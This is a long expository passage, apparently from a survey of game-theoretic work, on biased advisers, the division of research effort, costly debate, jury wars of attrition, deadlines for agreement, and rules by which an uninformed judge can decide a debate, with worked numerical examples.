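In an influential 1997 model, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole found that authority encourages an agent to become informed, because nobody can overrule how he uses what he learns. This might suggest that the adviser would work harder if the general let him decide, but Aghion and Tirole assumed that without information both parties would do the same thing.

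The general and her adviser would not. If he decides, he is 4 points better off than before when he has a report, because he can act on it exactly as he likes, and 16 points better off when he finds nothing, because he can send the 24,000 he wanted all along. The value of a report to him therefore falls from 20 points to 8, the same as for a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik call this complacency. They prove that if both parties can investigate and see whatever either finds, the general always does better by keeping the decision. If findings are private and she hands the decision over, she does best to give it to someone who shares her prior, but she does better by keeping it and taking advice from someone who disagrees with her slightly.

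An analyst who is determined to prove a department head wrong might therefore lose that determination if the head, impressed by it, puts the analyst in charge.

### When a contrarian is worth having

On a yes-or-no question, a different opinion also means a different degree of certainty, which changes the result. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right policy is worth 1 to both of them and the wrong one 0. The minister can learn which is right, but only through effort that he alone bears. If he is already 90% sure, learning the answer raises his expected payoff by 0.1, but if he is undecided it raises it by 0.5, so he will accept more effort to find out. Even a president who is 90% sure herself should appoint an undecided minister, because he is the most likely to check.

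In the full model, the minister also chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and his prior affects that choice. A completely undecided minister investigates the most, but he chooses the policy the president thinks is wrong more often than she would like. Her best choice is a minister who leans the same way she does but is less sure. This holds whether the minister makes the decision or only recommends a policy.

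The same example favours a contrarian if the president keeps the decision and will change her policy only if the minister shows her proof. The proof is then worth 0.9 to a minister who is 90% sure that she is wrong, because without it she will choose a policy that he gives only a 10% chance of being right. Ilinov and colleagues object that Che and Kartik's adviser can choose only how hard to look. They think an adviser who could choose his evidence more freely would likely look for different information, rather than more, to be persuasive. This is a conjecture, but the prosecutor who designed a test just incriminating enough to convict shows why it is plausible. A contrarian is therefore most useful when the decision maker can specify what counts as an investigation, for example by naming the experiment she wants to see.

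A later paper, *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023), compares advisers with different preferences. It defines a contrarian as an expert biased against the decision that the decision maker would take without advice, and a conformist as one biased towards it. If the expert is fully informed, or can easily learn fine details, which type is better depends on the shape of the prior. When the prior is symmetrical, the conformist is better if the prior has a single peak in the middle, and the contrarian is better if it has two peaks. If the expert can learn only coarse information, the contrarian is better because he acquires more of it on average.

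Evans and Reiche also favour the contrarian when evidence is verifiable, because he has less reason to hide findings that go against him. A conformist who finds evidence against the planned decision can hide it and still get the decision he wants. A contrarian gains little by staying silent, because the decision maker then goes ahead with the plan the contrarian dislikes.

A decision maker can also make a biased expert more useful by limiting what he may do. As Ilinov and colleagues describe *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), she can ban the action the expert would take if he learned nothing, which forces him to find out which of the others is best. Some difference in preferences helps because the action he would choose without investigating is then not the one she would choose, so she loses less by banning it. What each adviser knows also matters. *The Choice of Political Advisors*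 (Park and Squintani, 2024) studies a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a more biased one, or both. The aligned adviser's information is imprecise or overlaps with what the leader already knows, while the biased adviser's is more precise or independent. A leader who chooses advisers only for their loyalty may therefore learn little that is new.

### When effort can be reallocated by agreement

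Diego and Emilia have an unusually good basis for an agreement because, although they disagree about the gangs, they agree about who is better at investigating each one. If each takes the familiar gang instead of the unfamiliar one, the error rate falls from 0.2 to 0.19 for both gangs. This improves the evidence whatever anyone believes about who is guilty, so neither has to concede anything. If Emilia were no better than Diego in the south, he could still ask her to go there, but she would be giving up evidence she wants for evidence he wants, and he would have to offer her something in return.

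The detectives also need a reason to keep the agreement. A superior who assigns the cases would be enough. So would a long partnership, for the same reason as with the two doctors. With the original error rates, a long partnership works for detectives who care only about their own accuracy if there is at least a 76% chance that each case will be followed by another like it. If they care equally about their own and their partner's accuracy, the figure drops to 46%. Altruism makes cooperation much easier to sustain here, because each detective has more to lose if it breaks down, but it does not remove the dilemma.

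Diego can keep his side of the agreement and still think the northern gang is innocent. The philosopher Philip Kitcher extends this idea to science, where a community may need some members to work on ideas they consider inferior.

### Communities that back more than one hypothesis

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 who must choose between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. At first the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, but then Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. When the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. Each has responded correctly to the evidence, but a ruler who wanted the community to find the truth would think it foolish to put all the chemists on one theory when the two were so evenly matched.

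Kitcher works out the best division for a simpler problem, in which chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. He assumes that at most one method will succeed, and that everyone will recognize a correct answer. In one version, a method with n workers succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly additional workers help. If N workers are available and the better method has p₁ while the other has p₂, the number who should use the better method is

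n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the two methods have long-run chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3. The community should assign 57 chemists to the better method and 43 to the other, which gives it an 83% chance of success. If each chemist chose the more promising method, nobody would work on the other and the chance would be 60%. The last few dozen chemists would add almost nothing to the method they joined.

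Selfish chemists can do better than these high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist using the crowded method then has a reason to switch to the neglected one, where she would have fewer rivals. In the example, nobody wants to switch once 72 are using the better method and 28 the other, a division that gives the community an 81% chance of success. Kitcher concludes that ambition, and even some vices, can bring a community closer to the best division than a pure concern for choosing the right method.

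This doesn't always work. If a method achieves little until enough chemists use it, a chemist who switches to it alone has almost no chance of winning the prize, so a large community can get stuck on a single method. Kitcher's solution is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group of graduate students at once. He also assumes that scientists can judge each method's chances reasonably well, and defends this as the same kind of idealization philosophers make when they assign exact probabilities to theories.

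The argument also applies to theories. Suppose that a community gains u₁ if everyone works on the true theory and loses u₁ if everyone works on the false one. If it divides its efforts, it gains u₂ if one theory overcomes its problems and the other doesn't, and nothing if the question stays open. Kitcher shows that if there are enough workers for both theories, dividing is better whenever p × u₂ exceeds u₁ times the difference between the theories' probabilities, where p is the chance that the true theory will overcome its problems. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the expected gain from having everyone work on the more probable theory is only 0.02u₁. If p is one half and u₂ is half of u₁, the expected gain from dividing is 0.25u₁.

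Disagreement can divide the work of investigation without prizes or orders. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston after almost everyone else had given it up, and in the 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit continued to develop the theory of continental drift when physics seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a few such people, even if the holdouts were unreasonable. People with different priors can each work on the idea they find most promising and still cover several possibilities between them.

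But they may not divide the work well. Because they disagree, Diego and Emilia investigate different gangs, but each picks the one they are worse at investigating. If they swapped priors, so that each was unsure about the familiar gang and fairly confident that the other gang was innocent, each would choose the familiar gang whatever the other person did, without needing an agreement.

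## Arguing when it is costly to continue or to change one's mind

Investigating and arguing both take time and effort, and someone who loses a debate may have to rethink other things she believed. So even people who care about the truth have a reason to leave the arguing to somebody else, or to stop too soon.

### Arguments that rule positions out

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. A position labels every proposition under debate true or false, so n propositions allow 2ⁿ positions. Arguments eliminate positions; for example, "if p, then q" rules out exactly those on which p is true and q is false.

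The debaters start at random positions, and chance decides who speaks next. When an argument rules out a debater's position, she moves to the surviving position that requires her to change the fewest answers, choosing at random if there is a tie. After each argument the debate continues with probability δ. In the basic version, nobody can make an argument that rules out the truth. A debater's payoff is

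u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs she holds at the end, d is the number of times she has changed an answer, and w is the number of changes she will accept for one more true belief. Because of d, she isn't quite a truth-seeking agent, but she comes closer to being one as w grows.

Suppose two detectives, Diego and Emilia, debate which gangs are guilty. Diego thinks only the southern gang is guilty, and Emilia thinks only the northern gang is. In fact both gangs are guilty, so each detective is right about one gang. Diego does all the talking, and he always argues from a claim he accepts to one he rejects.

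| Diego's argument | Position it rules out | Diego moves to | Emilia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the southern gang did it, so did the northern | Southern only | Neither | Northern only |
| If the northern gang didn't do it, the southern did | Neither | Northern only | Northern only |
| If the northern gang did it, so did the southern | Northern only | Both | Both |

Both detectives end up with the truth, but Diego has changed three answers and Emilia only one, so his payoff is 2w − 3 and hers is 2w − 1. Each would have had w without a debate, so the debate was worthwhile for Emilia if w is above 1, but for Diego only if w is above 3. Diego was also unlucky, because after his first argument "both" was as close as "neither", and he would have reached the truth in one step if he had picked "both".

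Emilia could move directly to the correct position because Diego had ruled out every false alternative before he refuted her position. According to Handfield and colleagues, an ideally cooperative partner would argue in this order. If Diego had started with her position, she might have moved to "neither" and changed her mind more times before reaching the correct one.

### Four families of strategy

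A strategy in the model is a rule for choosing premises and a rule for choosing conclusions. Premises and conclusions can each come from what the speaker accepts, what the speaker rejects, what the opponent accepts or what the opponent rejects, which makes sixteen strategies. A debater can also refuse to take part, which ends the debate for both.

| Family | How its arguments work | Effect on the debaters |
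|---|---|---|
| Bold | From premises one debater accepts to a conclusion the same debater rejects | Always refutes that debater's position |
| Conservative | Use one debater's beliefs, but with a premise that debater rejects or a conclusion that debater accepts | Never refutes that debater's position |
| Compromising | Combine both debaters' beliefs | May refute a position, often only where the two disagree |
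| Refusenik | From a premise one debater rejects to a conclusion the other accepts, or no debate at all | Never refutes either position |

Diego was bold. If he had been a refusenik, he could have argued that if the southern gang is innocent, the northern gang must be guilty. This rules out only the possibility that neither gang is guilty, which nobody believes. It is the only valid argument of its kind here, so the debate would then have stalled with each detective still wrong about one gang.

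Handfield and colleagues calculated the outcome of every pairing of strategies in debates over three propositions. Pairs with at least one bold debater generally do best on collective accuracy, the average share of true beliefs. Two conservatives or two refuseniks do much worse, and accuracy varies widely among pairs with a compromiser but no bold debater.

### Leaving the refuting to someone else

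Bold debaters find the truth, but each debater would like the other to be the bold one. When δ is 0.8, the problem this creates depends on w. When w is 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that both compromise, but each does better with a conservative strategy. When w is 4.5, they face a snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. If Emilia argues against her own position, Diego's best reply is a compromising strategy that disturbs his beliefs less often. If he does that, her best reply is to keep arguing against her own position. They would find the truth faster if both were bold, as they are when w is 9.5.

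Refusing to debate is always an equilibrium too, because if Emilia refuses, what Diego planned to say makes no difference. When the debaters care little about truth, it is usually the only equilibrium worth considering. They agree to disagree, and on average each is right about half the propositions.

A stronger wish for truth usually makes the pair more accurate, but accuracy can fall as w rises in a narrow range between the weights at which debaters refuse to talk and those at which one of them is bold. No pair of fixed strategies is stable there, so each debater has to randomize. Emilia will randomize only if her options are equally good for her. If she cares more about truth, the more productive option becomes more attractive, and her options become equally good again only if Diego more often chooses strategies that frustrate her search. The same happens to him, and both end up less accurate.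 This dip doesn't depend on how Handfield and colleagues choose among several equilibria, but it does require debaters to randomize in exactly the right proportions, so it is a poor prediction of what any two people will do. It is still a good counterexample to the idea that caring more about truth always helps.

Invalid arguments change the model's advice more. Suppose both detectives have correctly concluded that both gangs did it, and Diego then persuades Emilia that if the southern gang did it, the northern gang didn't. That eliminates "both", and since eliminated positions never return, they will always be wrong about at least one gang. Bold debaters are the most vulnerable to such errors, because they keep producing arguments until only one position is left. When arguments can be invalid, a long debate between two bold debaters is less accurate than one between less argumentative people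 who reach a stalemate. Debaters also need to care much more about truth before they will debate at all.

### Jurors who pay for time

*A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models a debate in which talking takes time but changing one's mind carries no penalty. Two jurors, Lones and Moritz, each have private evidence about a defendant whom they initially thought equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Lones's evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by a, and Moritz's multiplies the odds of innocence by b. Given both, the probability of guilt is a/(a + b), so an impartial observer would side with whoever has the stronger evidence.

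The jurors are slightly biased. Lones is a hawk, who loses 1 + β if they acquit a guilty person and 1 − β if they convict an innocent one. Moritz is a dove, and his losses are the reverse. If β is 0.2 for both, Lones wants to convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.4, and Moritz only when it is above 0.6. Both want to convict someone they know is guilty and acquit someone they know is innocent.

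Lones and Moritz take turns proposing a verdict until one agrees with the other, and each incurs a waiting cost κ per round. They can't announce a and b directly. This restriction represents the difficulty of explaining to someone else why a witness seemed unreliable. A juror with weak evidence gives in early, so the longer Lones holds out, the stronger Moritz should think Lones's evidence is.

### Giving up and being persuaded

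Let b be 4. Moritz then wants an acquittal as long as a is below 6, the point at which the probability of guilt reaches 0.6. Suppose that if he holds out, Lones will concede in the next round provided a is below 5. Moritz would want an acquittal in all of those cases, and Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call him intransigent. If he eventually gives in, he still thinks the verdict is wrong but no longer thinks it worth fighting.

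Now suppose Lones will concede in the next round if a is anything up to 8. Moritz might then win when a is 7.5, although he would want a conviction if he knew the value of a. He is ambivalent, and when he concedes, it is because he has come to agree with Lones.

This difference determines how Moritz reacts if Lones becomes tougher and concedes in fewer cases. If Lones's limit drops from 5 to 4.5, an intransigent Moritz loses victories he wanted. Holding out is worth less to him, so he gives in sooner. If the limit drops from 8 to 7, an ambivalent Moritz loses only victories he would have regretted. As long as the burden of waiting is small enough, holding out is now safer, because Lones will stand firm when the evidence for guilt is strong. Moritz therefore becomes tougher too.

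Two unbiased jurors with the same waiting costs are always ambivalent. By the time Moritz is ready to concede with b equal to 4, he would already have conceded with any weaker evidence. If he holds out anyway, Lones knows that b is at least 4 and will concede even if his own a is slightly higher, in which case Moritz would rather lose.

Both jurors are intransigent if their biases are large, or if they have any bias and waiting costs are very small. When waiting costs are that small, only a narrow range of jurors concedes in each round, so when Lones is about to concede, his evidence is never strong enough to make Moritz regret winning.

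### Why slightly partisan jurors make fewer mistakes

If Lones becomes a little more hawkish, he pushes harder for conviction, and fewer guilty people go free. If Moritz is ambivalent, he pushes back, so fewer innocent people go to prison too. The two then argue longer than unbiased jurors would and distinguish strong evidence from weak more finely. If Moritz is intransigent, he resists less instead, and wrongful convictions rise. But when both jurors' biases increase by the same amount, both kinds of error fall, even in an intransigent debate.

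Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues prove these results about errors only for the late stages of an open-ended debate. In a version that allows only one rebuttal, a more hawkish Lones causes more wrongful convictions, even though Moritz resists. They use the open-ended result to criticize peremptory challenges, which let lawyers remove jurors without giving a reason and so tend to remove the opinionated ones. England abolished these challenges in 1988. The argument requires opposing biases of similar strength, so it does not justify a jury whose members all lean towards conviction.

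More accurate verdicts also aren't necessarily better for the jurors. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Bognar, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Smith, 2008) shows that, in an earlier version of the model, two unbiased jurors can reach the best balance between mistakes and waiting. If partisan jurors make fewer mistakes than that, the extra time they take must outweigh the mistakes it prevents, at least for someone who weighs the two as the unbiased jurors do. The defendant, who doesn't lose the time the jurors spend, may still prefer partisan jurors.

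When each round has a small cost and the jurors argue for about N rounds, the cost of waiting is proportional to κN and the expected cost of mistakes is proportional to 1/N². The total is lowest when the cost of waiting is twice the expected cost of mistakes. If the cost per round falls to an eighth of its original value, the jurors should argue for twice as many rounds, and both costs fall to a quarter of their original values.

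### Devil's advocates

A juror may keep arguing for a verdict that he would reject if the decision were his alone. Suppose Lones is unbiased and his a is 3. Moritz has held out for so long that b must be at least 2.5 and is probably above 3, so Lones would acquit if he had to decide now. But if Lones insists on conviction for one more round, Moritz will concede if b is between 2.5 and 2.7, and in those cases conviction is the better verdict. If Moritz doesn't concede, Lones can still give in next time. Holding out takes one or two more rounds but keeps both verdicts possible, whereas agreeing now would end the debate.

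When biases and waiting costs are small, jurors can act as devil's advocates for any number of rounds, and both can do it at once. Playing devil's advocate stops being worthwhile for Lones when two rounds of waiting are worse for him than a wrongful conviction. Each juror understands what the other's persistence means, so this behaviour is not dishonest in the way that an advocate's concealment of evidence is. But an onlooker who took Lones's vote as a report of his credence would be mistaken.

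### When a deadline helps

Any fixed deadline makes unbiased, equally patient jurors worse off, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues report from companion work. Such jurors already stop when another round isn't worthwhile, so a deadline can only stop them too early. It also lets one juror win by refusing to give way until time runs out. But a late deadline probably does these jurors little harm. Bognar and colleagues show that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely the two jurors' evidence is to nearly cancel out, and then neither verdict is much better than the other.

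Deadlines are more useful when the parties also want different things. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) considers two people who must choose between their own proposals. Suppose two editors have each brought in a manuscript, and their publishing house can publish only one. A good manuscript is worth 10 to each editor and a mediocre one 4, and each editor gets another 2 if hers is chosen. At most one of the manuscripts is good, and each editor knows only the quality of her own. If they can't agree, they toss a coin.

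If they had to decide at once, an editor with a mediocre manuscript would give way only if she thought the chance that the other editor's manuscript was also mediocre was below 2/3. Above that, she would hold out for her 2 points, even though the house might lose a good book. Waiting can change her decision. Only an editor with a mediocre manuscript ever gives way, and she may do so at any time, so each day without a concession makes it more likely that the other manuscript is good.

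Concessions stop as the deadline approaches, because an editor who has held out this long would rather wait until the end. If she has become fairly confident by then that the other manuscript is good, she concedes at the last moment, and her silence was only stalling. Otherwise she never concedes, and the result is deadlock. If the deadline already leaves time for early concessions, extending it helps when the talks would otherwise end in deadlock but hurts when the editors are only stalling.

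The best deadline is the shortest one that gets every editor with a mediocre manuscript to concede by the end. It is longer when the editors initially think it more likely that both manuscripts are mediocre, unless they think this so likely that the loss from waiting exceeds the gain from a better choice. In that case, they should toss the coin immediately. Damiano and colleagues mention that Virginia requires couples to live apart for a year before a divorce if they are contesting the custody or support of a child, but only six months otherwise.

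Delay can encourage people to share information because it is unpleasant. In *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation* (2010), Damiano and colleagues describe two people whose conflict would prevent them from sharing any information if they had to decide immediately. When they vote repeatedly until they agree, they eventually share all of it. If delay is less unpleasant, they are less willing to vote honestly and take more rounds to agree, so making meetings more comfortable may increase the number needed. If a chair can impose only a limited delay after each disagreement, *Optimal delay in committees* (2021) finds that she should vary its length, so that the members alternate between conceding as much as they can and not conceding at all.

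A fixed number of rounds also affects whether it is better to propose first or last. *The Order of Move in a Conversational War of Attrition* finds by computation that making the last proposal is an advantage if the jurors are more biased than impatient, and making the first is an advantage if they are more impatient than biased. Without a final round, the juror who proposes first always has the advantage.

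### Where the two models disagree

Neither model includes an outside judge, and the two have conflicting implications for how participants should argue. In the debate about the gangs, a detective who protects his own position leaves the other to do the refuting, and both learn more slowly. Among jurors, refusing to concede can make the verdict more accurate, because jurors can show that they have strong evidence only by holding out. The models also differ on how people respond to a partner who works harder for the truth. Diego relaxes when Emilia is bold, while an ambivalent Moritz pushes back harder when Lones does.

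They also conflict on when to stop. Two unbiased jurors should argue until one is persuaded, if neither misunderstands what the other's persistence means. Debaters who sometimes accept bad arguments may do better to stop at a stalemate. A time limit is therefore easier to justify for people who often make reasoning mistakes than for careful people with a lot of private evidence to convey.

Ann and Bob have already shared all their evidence, so if Ann refuses to change her estimate, Bob can't infer that she knows something he doesn't. If each waited for the other to give in, the outcome would therefore favour whichever of them minds waiting less. An argument that rules out one of their estimates could still help them, because it doesn't depend on private evidence. For example, Ann might show that Bob's estimate requires the novelist to write faster than he ever has, which Bob thinks is impossible.

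## Designing the rules of a debate before an uninformed judge

Suppose Ann and Bob argue the case before Carole instead of trying to convince each other, and each earns a bonus if she rules in their favor. Carole can't rely on either of them to mention facts that hurt their own side. But she can decide who speaks, in what order, and what a debater must show to win. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which rules give a judge with little time the best chance of deciding correctly.

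### Two facts out of five

In their model, five facts bear on the decision. Bob argues for paying the advance and Ann for refusing it. Each fact is equally likely to favour either of them, independently of the others. All five carry the same weight, so the right decision is the one that at least three facts favour. Ann and Bob know all the facts and Carole knows none. The evidence is verifiable, so a debater can withhold a fact but can't fake one.

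There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If Carole had time to look at three facts, she could ask Bob for three that favour him, pay if he produced them, and never be wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein give her time for only two. They count one mistake for each combination in which the wrong side wins when both debaters argue as well as they can.

Suppose Carole hears only Bob. If any two favourable facts persuade her, she makes ten mistakes, because exactly two facts favour him in ten of the states. She does better if she restricts which pairs count. For example, she can put facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and pay only if Bob shows two from the same group. If three facts favour him, at least two of them are in the same group, so he never loses when he should win. He wins wrongly in only four states, and no rule for a single speaker produces fewer mistakes.

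If Ann and Bob each show one fact simultaneously, even the best rule makes five mistakes. Under one of these best rules, Carole arranges the facts in a circle and sides with Bob unless Ann's fact is next to his. In ten closely divided states, neither debater has a fact that is sure to win, so each has to guess what the other will show, and Carole is wrong half the time.

The judge makes the fewest mistakes, three, if Bob shows a fact and Ann then chooses her reply. The table gives one of the best rules.

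| Bob shows | Replies that win for Ann | Replies that lose for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 or 5 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 3 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 favour Bob. He shows fact 2, which Ann can beat only with fact 3 or 5. Ann has neither, so Carole pays, which is the right decision. Bob had to open with fact 2, because Ann could have beaten fact 3 with fact 4, and fact 5 with fact 1 or 4.

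If facts 1, 3 and 5 favour Bob, he should win again, but Ann can answer 1 with 2, and either 3 or 5 with 4, so Carole wrongly refuses the advance. In the other two mistakes, she wrongly grants it. If only facts 1 and 2 favour Bob, he shows 1, and Ann lacks 2, the only fact that answers it. If only 3 and 4 favour him, he shows 3, and Ann lacks 4, the only fact that answers it.

### Why the best reply depends on the argument

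Fact 3 is a winning reply to fact 2 but not to fact 1, although all three are equally good evidence. This is because when Bob opens with fact 2, he in effect claims to have 3 and 5 as well, so Ann can refute him by producing either one. If she shows 4 instead, she contradicts nothing he has claimed, and Carole, who has seen only facts 2 and 4, can infer that Ann has neither 3 nor 5.

The same reasoning explains why no rule of this kind leads to fewer than three mistakes. Bob has five possible openings, so he can make at most five such claims, but ten sets of three facts would entitle him to win. If he claimed three facts in every opening, five of those sets would have no matching claim, and Carole would make five mistakes. A claim to only two facts, such as 1 and 2, covers three of the ten sets, but it also lets Bob win when he has just those two. Two claims to two facts and three claims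 to three facts can cover nine sets, which leaves one mistake against him and two in his favour. With only one claim to two facts, there are at least four mistakes, and with three or more there are at least three.

Under this rule, Bob wins if he opens with 1 and Ann replies with 3, and also if he opens with 3 and she replies with 1. Neither argument defeats the other as a reply, although it is natural to assume that one of any two must. Every rule that makes only three mistakes has such pairs, because it has at most eight winning replies and five facts form ten pairs.

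Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge a reply by the argument it answers, and they asked students at Tel Aviv University some questions. In one, two friends debate which of two television channels is better, and an expert has written a report on each weekday's programmes. The first friend cites Tuesday's report. The second has time to cite either Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favour the second friend's channel. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday. Someone who skips Wednesday seems to admit that Wednesday's report favoured the first friend's channel.

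The other surveys gave similar results. In one, 38 students were asked to counter evidence that education had declined in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* reports a later survey about a band, in which about 66% preferred to answer praise for the musician on the far left by criticizing the second from the left rather than the fourth.

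These were small groups of students answering hypothetical questions, and Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed. The students chose replies they thought would persuade, but nobody measured whether listeners were persuaded. Some students may also have assumed that education follows similar trends in neighbouring countries, which would make Manila better evidence about Bangkok's region. The television question is less open to this objection, but almost a third of the students chose Thursday. The answers also don't suggest that people use the best rule, which accepts 2 but not 3 as a reply to 4 and so isn't based on closeness.

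The best rule is also hard to put into words. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule for the five cities. Ann must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, and no rule for replies based only on that distinction leads to fewer. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities that are both in the Far East or both outside it leads to only four. So if the rules must be simple, Carole may do better to hear only one side.

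Carole can avoid mistakes if Bob is allowed to make claims without proving them. He names three facts that he says favour him, and Ann wins only if she can show that one of them favours her. She can do this exactly when Bob has fewer than three favourable facts. Carole has to check only one fact. Bob can lie, but lying doesn't help him. Longer debates also use this idea.

### When one side has more to say

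Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider a judge who wants to know which side has more evidence when both have plenty. In their example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. She believes that 32 of 40 past increases point one way and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists who know every case argue for opposite sides, and she has time to check four cases from each. Both can easily find four that support their side, so she learns nothing when they do.

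But the economists differ in how much choice they have. The one with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 different sets of four, while the other can choose from only 70. The politician can measure this difference with a test unrelated to wages. If she says she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more cases will find it easier to present such countries.

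A more systematic method is to rank all possible sets of four at random, publish the ranking, and rule for whoever names the higher-ranked set. Each economist then names the highest-ranked set available. The weaker side wins only if the best of all the available sets is one of its 70. Heckett and Conitzer don't work out this probability for their example, but their general formula gives

70 / (35,960 + 70) = 70 / 36,030 ≈ 0.0019,

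or about one wrong ruling in 515.

The rule is so accurate partly because each economist names several cases. If they named only one each, the weaker side would win 20% of the time, and with two each, about 5%. The example also makes the method look a little better than it is. A politician who knew the numbers were exactly 32 and 8 could ask one economist for nine cases and never be wrong, with only one more check. But the ranking works even if she doesn't know the numbers, as long as one side has many more cases than the other.

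She can do even better if each economist knows which cases the other could cite. For each economist, she marks about one in every 222 sets at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, she tosses a coin in advance to decide which one wins, and publishes the results. On average, the stronger side can use about 162 marked sets and the weaker side 0.3. The weaker side therefore usually has none and loses. If it has one, about half of the stronger side's marked sets will beat it, and the stronger side knows which to choose. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the probability of a wrong ruling can be as low as about one in 29,000.

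If the better side has w arguments and the worse side has l, the random ranking errs with probability l/(w + l). A tenfold advantage therefore gives an error rate of about 9%. If each side knows which arguments the other could make, the best rule's error falls faster than any fixed power of l/w as w/l grows. Without that knowledge, no rule can guarantee much better results than the random ranking.

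To prove this, Heckett and Conitzer imagine that the better side has all m possible arguments and the worse side has a random n of them, which the better side can't identify. The worse side can choose an argument as if it had all m, and give up if it doesn't have the one it chose. It has the chosen argument with probability n/m, and the contest is then even on average, so the error is at least n/(2m). The ranking's error in this case is n/(m + n), which is less than twice that bound.

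Having more arguments can hurt the side that should win. Suppose the worse side can make only one of the moves in rock-paper-scissors, and the better side can make only the move that beats it. The usual rules then always pick the right winner. But if the better side can make any of the three moves and doesn't know which one the other side has, no rule can bring the error below 1/6.

### Finding a good rule and keeping to it

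Random rules are often good but seldom perfect. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into debates. Each puzzle lists conditions, and a condition holds if at least one of several statements has the truth value specified for it. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. The corresponding debate has a perfect rule only if they can.

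Measuring how often a given rule errs is much easier, but still takes time proportional to some power of the size of the full description. In the wage example, a rule is a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. These difficulties are good reasons not to insist on a perfect rule, but a judge can still use a random ranking.

Heckett and Conitzer also assume that the judge can commit to her rule. Carole doesn't need to commit under Glazer and Rubinstein's table of replies. If Bob shows 1 and Ann replies with 3, Carole infers that Ann doesn't have 2. Bob then has at least two facts and deserves to win unless 4 and 5 both favour Ann, so siding with him is right three times out of four. If Ann replies with 2, Carole should think there is only a 20% chance that Bob deserves to win.

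But if Carole announced nothing, the three could settle into a worse equilibrium. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, Bob shows the lowest-numbered fact that favours him, Ann replies with the next one that favours her, and Carole treats every fact they skip as a concession, which leads her to make seven mistakes. So announcing the better rule is useful even if nothing forces her to follow it.

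Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, prove a broader result for a single speaker with verifiable evidence and a judge who can only accept or reject. If the number of possible states is finite, any rule that is best when the judge can commit to it is also one she could be willing to follow without commitment, though whether she is willing can depend on how the speaker behaves. In their example, a television producer wants a guest with firm political views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 0.2 each, a pretender who can talk like either with probability 0.3, or an ignorant person who can talk like neither with probability 0.3. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who can talk like a hawk or a dove. But if every pretender talks like a dove, someone who sounds like a dove is more likely to be a pretender than a dove, and she will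 want to break the rule. She is willing to follow it if half the pretenders talk like hawks and half like doves.

The result fails if the judge has a third option. In a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's counterexample, a novelist has finished some chapters with probability 0.6. Carole gains 1 by paying a small advance if he has and a large one if he hasn't, loses 1 if she pays the wrong advance, and gets 0 if she pays nothing. His agent wants as much money as possible and can hide the chapters but not fake them. Carole does best to promise a small advance if she sees chapters and nothing if she doesn't, for an expected payoff of 0.6. But if the agent then shows her nothing, she can tell that there are no chapters and will want to pay the large advance. An agent who foresees this has a reason to hide any chapters. If she can't commit to her promise, her expected payoff falls to 0.2.

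Commitment can also matter when the sender wants both to inform and to persuade. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that even a small wish to persuade can do a lot of damage if the receiver can't commit.

The politician with the random ranking may be tempted to ignore it when she hears a vivid case. If the economists expect this, they will choose vivid cases, and she will no longer be able to tell from their choices who had more to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer point out that in a debate with several turns, a judge sees how a debater replied but not how he would have replied to a different argument, so she can't enforce a rule that depends on both.

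### Arguments that are false, unequal or impossible to check

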